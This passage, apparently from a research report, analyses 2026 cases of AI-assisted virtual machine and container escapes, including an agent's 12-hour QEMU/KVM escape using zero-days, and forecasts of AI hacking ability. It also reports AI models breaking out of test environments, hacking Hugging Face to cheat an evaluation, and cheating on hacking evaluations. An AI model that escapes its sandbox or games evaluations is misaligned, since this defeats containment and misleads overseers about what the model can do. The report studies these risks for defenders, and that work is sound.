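| Trail of Bits, first attempt | August 2026 | QEMU and KVM | Crash of the host | Setting the task, rebooting |
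| Trail of Bits, second attempt | August 2026 | QEMU and KVM | Working escape through known flaws | Setting the task, rebooting |
| Trail of Bits, third attempt | August 2026 | QEMU and KVM | Working escape using three zero-days | Setting the task, rebooting |
| Trail of Bits, separate target | August 2026 | Firecracker | Crash of the host | Setting the task, rebooting |
| PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) | October 2026 | Host kernel beneath Firecracker | Memory leak on a live service, working escape in a lab | Directing the search, checking the findings |
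| Vghost (CVE-2026-74580) | October 2026 | Host kernel beneath QEMU | Working escape in one configuration | Unclear |

### Two flaws without a proven escape

The earliest case is a flaw in VirtualBox, Oracle's desktop hypervisor. The data security company Cyera found it with AI help, and Oracle patched it in July 2025. Its severity score of 8.2 measures the harm a working exploit could do, but doesn't show that anyone built one. VirtualBox is also fairly easy to exploit, judging by the small prize for doing so at the Pwn2Own hacking contest.

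In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a memory error in a harder target without human help. The target was a small, carefully written virtual machine monitor in a memory-safe language, as Firecracker is. They did not name the product because the flaw had no patch yet. The flaw let a hostile guest corrupt the memory of a program on the host. The researchers thought this would be easy to turn into a crash, but the model could not build a working exploit. Google's rewards for KVM imply a similar division between discovery and exploitation.

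### Copy Fail and other kernel flaws

Copy Fail was the first case in the table to produce a working escape. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw using Xint Code, its AI tool for analysing source code. The flaw had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. Lee reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and it became public at the end of April. It lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and Theori's exploit worked on four major versions of Linux. Because containers share the host's kernel, the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) advised operators to protect container hosts as soon as possible.

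Accounts differ on how long the AI search took. The best figure comes from Theori, which Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, quotes as saying the scan took about an hour after a single prompt. Someone had already decided to scan the kernel's cryptography code, a small part of the kernel, and the figure excludes the work of confirming the flaw and building the exploit. Some accounts credit the find to "an AI system" and others to Lee, but each describes only part of what happened.

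Theori's one-hour figure also excludes any scans that found nothing. As with Anthropic's OpenBSD search, the expected cost of a discovery has to include the failures. Even if 100 one-hour scans failed for each one that succeeded, though, the search would take only about four days of machine time. Bugcrowd compares the hour with the $500,000 that Zerodium once advertised for a top Linux zero-day. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because a broker also pays for secrecy and exploitation, but it does show that AI found a kind of flaw that had commanded high prices with little searching.

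AI later helped researchers find other kernel flaws. Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* describes GhostLock, which Nebula Security credits to its AI platform, VEGA. The article warns that an attacker in a container might be able to use the flaw to control the host. In July, Lee Jia Jie of STAR Labs, the company whose researcher escaped ESXi at Pwn2Own, published another kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53264. It gives an ordinary user full control of a machine, but nobody has demonstrated a container escape with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* reports that Lee found it during an internship, in his first work on the Linux kernel.

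The internship case matters for the security margin because the margin includes the cost of skilled time. If a newcomer with AI tools can find a kernel zero-day, more people can do the work and each costs less to hire. But one success is weak evidence, and an intern at a leading offensive security company probably has more talent and better advice than most newcomers.

### Trail of Bits' test of GPT-5.6-Cyber

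The most informative public test of an AI system against a hypervisor is in Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (26 August 2026). The company had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber through Patch the Planet. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the model has extra training in exploit development and security research. It will also write some attack tools that OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses to write.

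A Trail of Bits engineer asked the model to escape from the kind of virtual machine the engineer normally used to isolate agents. The virtual machine ran under QEMU and KVM on a development computer with Debian 12, an older release of Linux that still receives security updates. The engineer presented the task as a hacking contest in which the agent had to read a particular file on the host. The agent could do anything inside the guest and could fetch source code and research papers, but it had to keep a log of its findings. The engineer gave it little guidance and mainly had to restart the computer when the agent froze it.

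The author counts three escapes, but only two of them fit the usual meaning of the word.

The first attempt ended after about an hour, when the host froze. The agent had noticed that the host's kernel was vulnerable to Januscape, the KVM flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, and had written its own exploit because none was public. The exploit did not work properly, and the agent did not gain access to the host. The author has "no doubt" that more revision would have fixed the exploit, which is plausible. Even without access, crashing a shared server matters because it stops every other customer's virtual machine.

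The engineer then installed every kernel update that Debian 12 offered. On the second attempt, the agent escaped by combining two flaws in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. The engineer had not known what libslirp was. The library's developers had already fixed both flaws, but they had not labelled one of them as a security problem, and Debian's version included neither fix.

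For the third attempt, the engineer built QEMU and libslirp from their developers' latest source code and left out every QEMU feature the virtual machine did not need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, delegating parts of the work to many copies of itself. It abandoned several approaches before finding a reliable escape that used four flaws. Three were zero-days, one each in QEMU, KVM and libslirp. The fourth was a KVM flaw that the kernel's developers had fixed without recognising it as a security issue, so Debian had not yet included the fix.

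Trail of Bits lists four more flaws that the agent found but did not use. Three of them, two in QEMU and one in libslirp, were also unknown at the time, so the test produced six zero-days. The working escape used three of the six. In OpenAI's FreeBSD search, seven of 34 confirmed flaws led to a demonstration exploit. The samples are small and the goals were different, but an agent searching for an escape seems to find a higher share of useful flaws than one searching for bugs in general.

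Removing features also helped, but it did not stop the agent. One of the unused QEMU flaws could not be reached because the virtual machine had no display, but the agent found another route.

### How much the setup helped

The engineer ran the test on one computer, and the agent escaped from the most up-to-date configuration once. This proves that such an escape is possible, but not how often an agent would succeed. With one success in one trial, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 2.5%. Trail of Bits does not give the cost of the run.

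The older Linux release made the task easier. The second escape depended on it, as did one of the four flaws used in the third. A host with the newest kernel would not have had that flaw. The agent might have found a replacement, since it had found three zero-days it did not need, but the engineer did not test this. The third attempt therefore shows an escape that relied on zero-days, but not an escape from a fully patched host.

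The engineer had also turned off the processor protections that limit leaks between programs, but this did not affect the outcome. The agent noticed that the protections were off and tried to use the leaks to read the host's memory, but gave up because the results were too unreliable.

Starting the agent outside the guest matters more, because it could try again after crashing the virtual machine, which would have stopped an agent running inside. It may also have been able to learn things about the host that are hard to see from inside the guest. This setup made cheating possible, which the engineer accepted because the final exploit could be checked afterwards. Developers have patched two of the six zero-days, which gives some outside confirmation of the flaws themselves.

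A human attacker who uses an AI system has these advantages, because they can rehearse on their own computer, crash it as often as necessary, and then use the finished exploit on a rented virtual machine that has the same flaws. A misbehaving agent confined to a company's virtual machine would have had to work without being able to observe the host, and each frozen host would have alerted somebody. The result is therefore stronger evidence about attacks by criminals and governments than about escapes by agents acting on their own.

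Twelve hours is also about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a human expert. Evidence from contests and disclosures suggested that an expert needs between about three weeks (120 working hours) and half a year to escape a general-purpose hypervisor. Comparing elapsed time understates the agent's effort, however, because many copies of it were working at once. The engineer had also set up a convenient test machine for it.

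The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker. It froze the host using further flaws in the Linux kernel, all of which the kernel's developers had already fixed. The author thinks it might have escaped with more time, but still describes Firecracker as a much harder target. One failure is as weak statistically as one success, since it is consistent with a true success rate of up to 97.5%. But the agent had found six zero-days in the software around the larger hypervisor, and against Firecracker it only caused a crash using known flaws, which supports the argument for a small attack surface.

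### The Vercel challenge and PwnEscape

Trail of Bits published this result during Vercel's sandbox contest, which ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026 and had a total pool of $1 million. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai reported the contest's critical finding, PwnEscape. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed the finding on 3 October, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026).

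The flaw is in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), not in KVM, where Rauch and the first news reports placed it. Firecracker's small size and use of Rust gave no protection because the mistake was in code beneath it. pwn.ai found no misconfiguration and considered Vercel's sandbox better protected than the industry norm. Prompt patching would not have helped either, since no patch existed.

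Yibelo read small pieces of the host's memory from Vercel's live service and could repeat this as often as he liked. Vercel confirmed the leak. He also crashed a host, which stopped every sandbox on it, and gained administrator control of a host, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. He stressed that this was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment." Vercel added that no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

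Testing the full attack in a lab was responsible, because a crash on the live service would have hurt customers, but it leaves open how well the exploit would have worked on Vercel's servers. Its success on a close copy of the software is good evidence that it would have worked at least some of the time, and the confirmed leak shows that the live service had the same flaw.

AI did much of the reasoning but did not work alone. Yibelo told The Hacker News that GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in a system his company had built to keep track of ideas, failed attempts and test results over long research sessions. The people at pwn.ai directed the investigation, challenged the model's findings, and checked the interesting ones against real kernels. The hours they spent and the number of false leads they rejected are not public. PwnEscape is therefore a success for experts with a strong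 model and good tools, not an unaided AI escape.

Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, notes that Firecracker had withstood a similar test a month before PwnEscape. In the earlier test, a specialist hacking model worked almost alone and only crashed the host. In PwnEscape, a general model working under expert direction helped to produce an escape. Human direction may account for the difference, but so could more time, better tools or luck. If it was mostly direction, how long microVMs keep their remaining security margin depends on how soon models can choose promising leads and reject bad ones without an expert.

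Wallen reports in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* that Yibelo received $50,000, the contest's maximum. That is 5% of the pool, and half of what Pwn2Own had offered in May for a Firecracker escape that nobody attempted. AI tools may have made the work worthwhile for a smaller prize. But Vercel also publicised its contest widely and gave researchers two weeks on a live target, while Pwn2Own required a finished exploit on a fixed day. The difference between the prizes is therefore not a clean measure of falling cost. In November pwn.ai reported another escape, from Firecracker itself.

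### Vghost and OpenAI's own tests

Tencent's Zhuque Lab published the Vghost flaw on 12 October, ten weeks after releasing a fix. The flaw is in the part of the Linux kernel that speeds up input and output for virtual machines, and it affects nearly a decade of kernel versions. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) attributes its long survival to two individually reasonable changes, made in 2017 and 2020, that were dangerous in combination. A reviewer who saw only one of the changes could easily have missed the problem. An AI system that can read both pieces of code at once may be better at finding this kind of mistake, though one case can't establish that.

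Tencent demonstrated two attacks. The first lets an ordinary user on the host take full control of it, and worked reliably on five current Linux systems. The second is a virtual machine escape, in which a guest takes control of the QEMU program running it. The escape works only if the operator has chosen a particular combination of device settings, so Vghost threatens far fewer virtual machines than a flaw in the default setup would. Vghost is also of limited use from an ordinary container, which normally cannot access the device involved. There was no sign of real attacks when the details were published.

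The Hacker News credits AI with finding the flaw, but that does not establish who built the demonstrations. Vghost is good evidence that AI can help find old mistakes in virtualization code, but much weaker evidence that an AI system can use one to escape by itself.

OpenAI said in October that agents it had assigned to attack its own research systems had found virtual machine escapes (The Hacker News, *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication*, 2026).

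### Incidents over the network

Between July and September, several AI agents reached outside systems over the network from test or training environments. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware* reports at least four disclosures of such incidents within a month. These cases show that agents can find zero-days and will sometimes use them without being told to. Like other network incidents, they don't show how hard it is to break a kernel or hypervisor.

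### Which of the five events have happened

The first two events have clearly happened, and the third has happened with small qualifications. People and AI systems have achieved the fourth together, but no public evidence yet shows that the fifth has happened. The dates below are publication dates, and the events happened earlier.

| Event | Ordinary containers | General-purpose virtual machines | MicroVMs |
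|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a misconfiguration (first event) | March 2026, or September 2024 on a looser count | No case above | No case above |
| Use of a known vulnerability (second event) | March 2026 | August 2026 | Crash only, August 2026 |
| Use of a zero-day (third event, or fourth for microVMs) | April 2026, with some human help | August 2026, with one known flaw in the chain | October 2026, with people directing the work |
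| Cheap and reliable use of zero-days (fifth event) | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The March date for containers is when Marchand and colleagues published their first benchmark results. The looser count includes a test of OpenAI's o1 model, published in September 2024, in which the model reached a file through a container management service that the testers had left open by mistake. Because the service was available over the network, the case is on the border between a misconfigured container and a network attack.

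The third event is harder to date for containers because no single public case meets every part of the definition. Copy Fail works as a container escape, but a person chose where to search, and it is unclear from Theori's account who wrote the exploit. Mythos Preview found and exploited Linux kernel flaws without help in the same month, but Carlini and colleagues started it as an ordinary user of the machine rather than inside a container, where a filter might have blocked some of its routes. Together, the two cases cover every step, so an AI system could very likely have carried out the whole attack on an ordinary container by April 2026, even if nobody published a demonstration.

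The third Trail of Bits attempt is the best-documented case for general-purpose virtual machines. The date could be later than August if every flaw in the chain must be a zero-day, but that makes little difference to an operator deciding what to run an agent in.

PwnEscape meets the technical part of the fourth event's definition, because it used a zero-day to take control of a host from a microVM in a patched and correctly configured system. It does not meet the requirement that the AI system work unaided, because experts guided the model throughout. The best public result for an AI system working almost alone against Firecracker is still a frozen host.

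The fifth event is probably closest for ordinary containers. Theori's search was short, and its exploit worked on several versions of Linux without adjustment. Such an exploit can be reused at almost no cost until operators install the fix. But the event requires an AI system to find new escapes cheaply and repeatedly, and every case here is a single success after an unknown number of failures. A better test would be to run the same agent many times against one fully updated host and publish the cost of each run. Even ten runs would help. If eight succeeded, the standard 95% interval for the true success rate would be 44% to 97%, far narrower than a single escape can give.

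## What trends in AI hacking ability predict

The escapes of 2026 prove that some AI systems can find escapes themselves, but they don't show how fast this ability is growing. Researchers track that growth with time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. Horizons for hacking tasks have doubled every few months since 2024. But a forecast made from that trend in February 2026 could easily have put the first AI escape from a general-purpose virtual machine in mid-2029, three years too late.

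### How researchers measure a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software engineering. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how it works. Professionals attempt each of METR's 228 tasks, typically about four times, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks without help, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success, *p*, to the task's length, *L*:

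*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(L)*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* = 0.5. The 80% horizon is always shorter. For example, if the odds halve each time a task doubles in length, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how long the model works on it. GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes on a task that AISI thought could take an expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today.

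To find a trend, researchers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve:

*H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)*

Here *H₀* is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *d* is the doubling time.

### Estimates of the doubling time

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a research note Sean Peters published in mid-2025, gives an early estimate of task-length horizons for hacking. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's doubling times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its latest horizons of 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, both above the fitted trend.

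AISI uses a stricter standard of 80% success and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above the trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

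| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Previous five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Not given | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculates | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

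Estimates of the doubling time for recent models agree fairly well, but forecasts based on them can still be far off. Peters put the best models' horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025. With a doubling time of 5 months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus measured 3.2 hours, over ten times as much. Some of that gap arises because the two studies used different tasks and different figures for how long humans take. Peters acknowledges that the first study relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, and that its longer tasks all came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which hackers break into specially built systems to find a hidden piece of text.

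*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026) extended such trends much further, using doubling times of 7 and 8 months to suggest that AI systems might automate months-long hacking campaigns "in a matter of years".

### Weaknesses in the measurements

Token limits make the measured horizons too short. AISI keeps its limit low so that it can compare old and new models, but an attacker has no reason to do the same. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

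Token limits also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of a large budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that tests with a fixed budget can increasingly understate what the best models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that raising the limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 and makes the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper. If those models' horizons double every 4.7 months at the low limit, they would double about every three months at the high one.

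The tests also have too few long tasks. AISI's suite has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time with that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it. If a model completes every task, the test can't show how long a task must be before the model starts to fail. METR's data has a similar problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates METR's horizons to tasks a working year long, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with a horizon above 16 hours. The rule avoids unreliable measurements, but it also removes the most capable models from the trend.

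The human times are uncertain too. UK AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. Errors in these times could make the horizons too long or too short. Undetected cheating would inflate them, because it would count as success. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

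Even if the task timings were perfect, some doublings in task length would be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason in principle why tasks longer than METR's current maximum of about 30 hours should follow the same pattern. A hypervisor escape probably takes an expert far longer than that, so any forecast of one depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

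### A forecast that missed by three years

Suppose that escaping a general-purpose hypervisor takes an expert 500 hours, or about 12 working weeks. This is an assumption, but it is within the range of a few weeks to half a year that contests and disclosures suggest. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026, the number of doublings needed is

*log₂(500 ÷ 3.2) ≈ 7.3*

At 5.7 months each, the required doublings take about 42 months, which gives a date of mid-2029. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months gives December 2028, and Lyptus's longer trend, with a doubling time of 9.8 months, gives early 2032.

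GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped a virtual machine under QEMU and KVM in August 2026. The trend predicted that by then the model would complete 6.6-hour tasks half the time, but this task was about 75 times longer.

Larger token budgets could explain much of the error. Lyptus's main results come from runs limited to 2 million tokens per task. With 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which brings the forecast forward by ten months. If the horizon kept growing at the same rate with each doubling of the budget, it would reach 500 hours at about 1.6 billion tokens. At the slower rate of gain in AISI's tests, it would take roughly 5 to 10 billion. These budgets would cost between about $1,400 and $8,500 at the $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI paid for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An expert's 500 hours would cost $62,500 at the $5,000 a week assumed earlier.

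This calculation extrapolates far from a few measurements, and the gains could stop well before a billion tokens. But AISI independently estimates that week-long tasks take models billions of tokens. It also notes that in MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. Trail of Bits has not published how many tokens GPT-5.6-Cyber used, so outsiders can't check whether the token budget explains the escape.

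A jump in ability between models explains less of the error. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The jump is relevant because the benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, which seems to be a large part of the work in a hypervisor escape. Even 13 months, however, is only about a third of the error. GPT-5.6-Cyber has no public time horizon, and its special training may have put it further ahead.

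The forecast also sets too high a bar for reliability. It uses a 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts, but a first demonstration needs only one success. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model with a horizon of 6.6 hours has a 1.3% chance of completing a 500-hour task, and 53 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. The halving is an assumption. If the odds fell by three quarters with each doubling instead, an even chance would take about 4,000 attempts.

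Real attempts are not independent either. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly in METR's data, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in only about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent. So a model that fails a task once will often keep failing it. This probably matters less in a search for escapes, because any usable flaw will do and each copy of the model can look in a different place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, divided its work among many copies of itself.

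An easier target or a wrong estimate of human hours changes the predicted date only a little. Halving the hours removes one doubling, which moves the date 5.7 months earlier. If the older Linux release and the convenient test setup made the August escape four times easier, that explains less than a year of the gap between the predicted date and the actual escape. For the trend to predict August 2026 exactly, an expert would have to be able to escape in less than seven hours, which is hard to believe when Pwn2Own pays $150,000 for an ESXi escape.

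The first five rows of the table start from Opus 4.6's horizon and change at most one assumption.

| Assumption | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | Mid-2029 |
| Model 7 months ahead of the trend | December 2028 |
| Budget of 10 million tokens | October 2028 |
| 120 expert hours instead of 500 | August 2028 |
| 5% chance of success instead of 50% | July 2027 |
| The larger budget, better model and lower success rate together | About March 2026 |

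No single change gives August 2026, but the three in the last row together give a date five months too early. Reasonable assumptions can therefore produce almost any date from early 2026 to mid-2029, and one escape can't show which of them are right. The most likely explanation is a larger budget combined with a lower standard of success, because the test differed from the benchmarks in both ways. If so, the trend may still have been right about how fast models were improving. It predicted when a model would succeed half the time on a small budget, and a search with a large budget can succeed long before that.

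This suggests that a time-horizon forecast gives too late a date for a first escape and is a better guide to when escapes become reliable. The trend may also predict the time between escapes from two targets better than the date of either one, because errors that affect both targets equally cancel out. If an expert takes four times as long to escape one hypervisor as another, the first is two doublings harder, so the escapes should come about 11 months apart at Lyptus's rate, or six months apart if the doubling time is three months.

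### Tests on simulated networks

As AISI ran out of tasks that were hard for models, it began to rely more on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over from an initial foothold. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and a planted 32-step attack route that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

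AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers analysed likely threats, reviewed its security and did not plant a route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

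Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above 73%, using the standard 95% interval. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Similar evidence about price and reliability is still missing for escapes. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

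AISI, which measures AI progress in hacking, was "caught off guard" by its speed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

An AI system that can break into a network may still be unable to escape its own container or hypervisor. A network has many machines, accounts and services, and an attacker can often get in by combining several small mistakes. An agent in a microVM has only one narrow interface to attack, and that interface may have no usable flaw. A model can also do well at one task and fail at the other. With experts guiding it, GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning behind PwnEscape, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. It had no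 help on Zero Energy, so it may have failed more because it struggles to work alone on a long task than because it lacks hacking skill.

The security company Irregular has a test that is closer to finding escapes. Its FrontierCyber benchmark asks models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of OpenAI's models:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
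|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success at least doubled at the first three levels, but neither model solved an elite challenge. If a microVM escape is more like an elite challenge than a hard one, when it happens could depend on an ability that had not appeared in these tests by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came after the August escape, so this jump cannot explain that escape, but it suggests that the ability behind the escape kept growing.

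### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can monitor the users of a closed model and block those who misuse it, but anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it in private. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before an ability spreads beyond the companies' control.

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short hacking tasks. On the simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 still matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks when AISI raised the token limit to 50 million, so the low limit does not explain the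 small gap. Lyptus estimated a similar lag of 5.7 months using an earlier model, GLM-5.

If the delay stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026, and one as capable as GPT-5.6-Cyber should appear between about December 2026 and March 2027. These dates could easily be too early. AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open-weight developers can reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, a joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was behind the leading closed US models. Developers of general open-weight models might also not copy GPT-5.6-Cyber's special training.

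The secret ESXi exploit was probably about two years old when ransomware groups began to use one of its flaws. With a capable open-weight model, criminals could search for new flaws themselves, and nobody could withdraw the model after its release.

Low costs could speed up the spread. A run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. A cheap model's chance of finding a hypervisor escape may be so close to zero that even 70 attempts would probably fail.

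Some of the ability has already spread without open weights. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds that publicly available models let people without expertise complete complex hacking tasks that were out of their reach in 2025. These were capture-the-flag exercises, not escapes, but they show that an attacker may need only a subscription to a closed model whose safeguards allow the work. The 4 to 7 months is therefore the delay before companies lose control of an ability entirely, and outsiders may be able to use it sooner.

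## Whether the supply of escape flaws can run out

Better AI systems would be less of a threat if their searches depleted the supply of flaws. Each flaw reported and fixed leaves one fewer for attackers, so a large enough search could make kernels and hypervisors safer than before. Security researchers have disputed since 2004 whether this happens in practice. Fixing flaws seems to make the rest harder to find for the people and tools already looking, but it gives much less protection against a far better searcher unless the software had few flaws to begin with.

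### The dispute over depletion

*Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 paper by the security consultant Eric Rescorla, tested whether fixing flaws depletes their supply. If it does, people should report fewer new flaws in a release as it ages. Rescorla used a US government database to follow four releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant fall in any. He also grouped flaws by the year in which the software containing them came out. Only the 1999 group showed a significant fall, and serious flaws did not run out any faster than the rest. The fastest depletion he could get from the data, a half-life of about 2.5 years, required ignoring a known bias.

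If the supply is practically endless, fixing one flaw hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while announcing it helps attackers break into machines that lack the fix. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, summarized his result by saying the supply of flaws seems "practically inexhaustible". Rescorla was more careful, saying that if there really was no depletion, the likely reason was that several people find the same few obvious flaws while a large stock of others stays almost untouched.

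Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, found depletion in OpenBSD. They traced 140 flaws, reported over 7.5 years, to the versions that had introduced them, which is more reliable than using a database's list of affected versions. Of the flaws that were in the code when the study began, people reported 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. A statistical model suggested that people had found 67.6% of these flaws by the end. The decline was slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. Ozment's 2005 paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but the larger data set did not support that estimate.

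The two results are more compatible than they look. OpenBSD's reporting rate took nearly four years to halve, slower than the 2.5 years Rescorla gave as the best case. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard on security, so depletion should be easier to see there than elsewhere. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became less vulnerable with time.

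A bigger problem is that neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching. Reports would fall if researchers lost interest in OpenBSD, even if plenty of flaws remained. Reports can also rise because people search harder. After the Heartbleed flaw drew attention to the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, its developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that when a project has few known vulnerabilities, its developers may not be looking for them. A lack of searching probably also explains KVM's short record before 2026.

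### How long flaws stay secret

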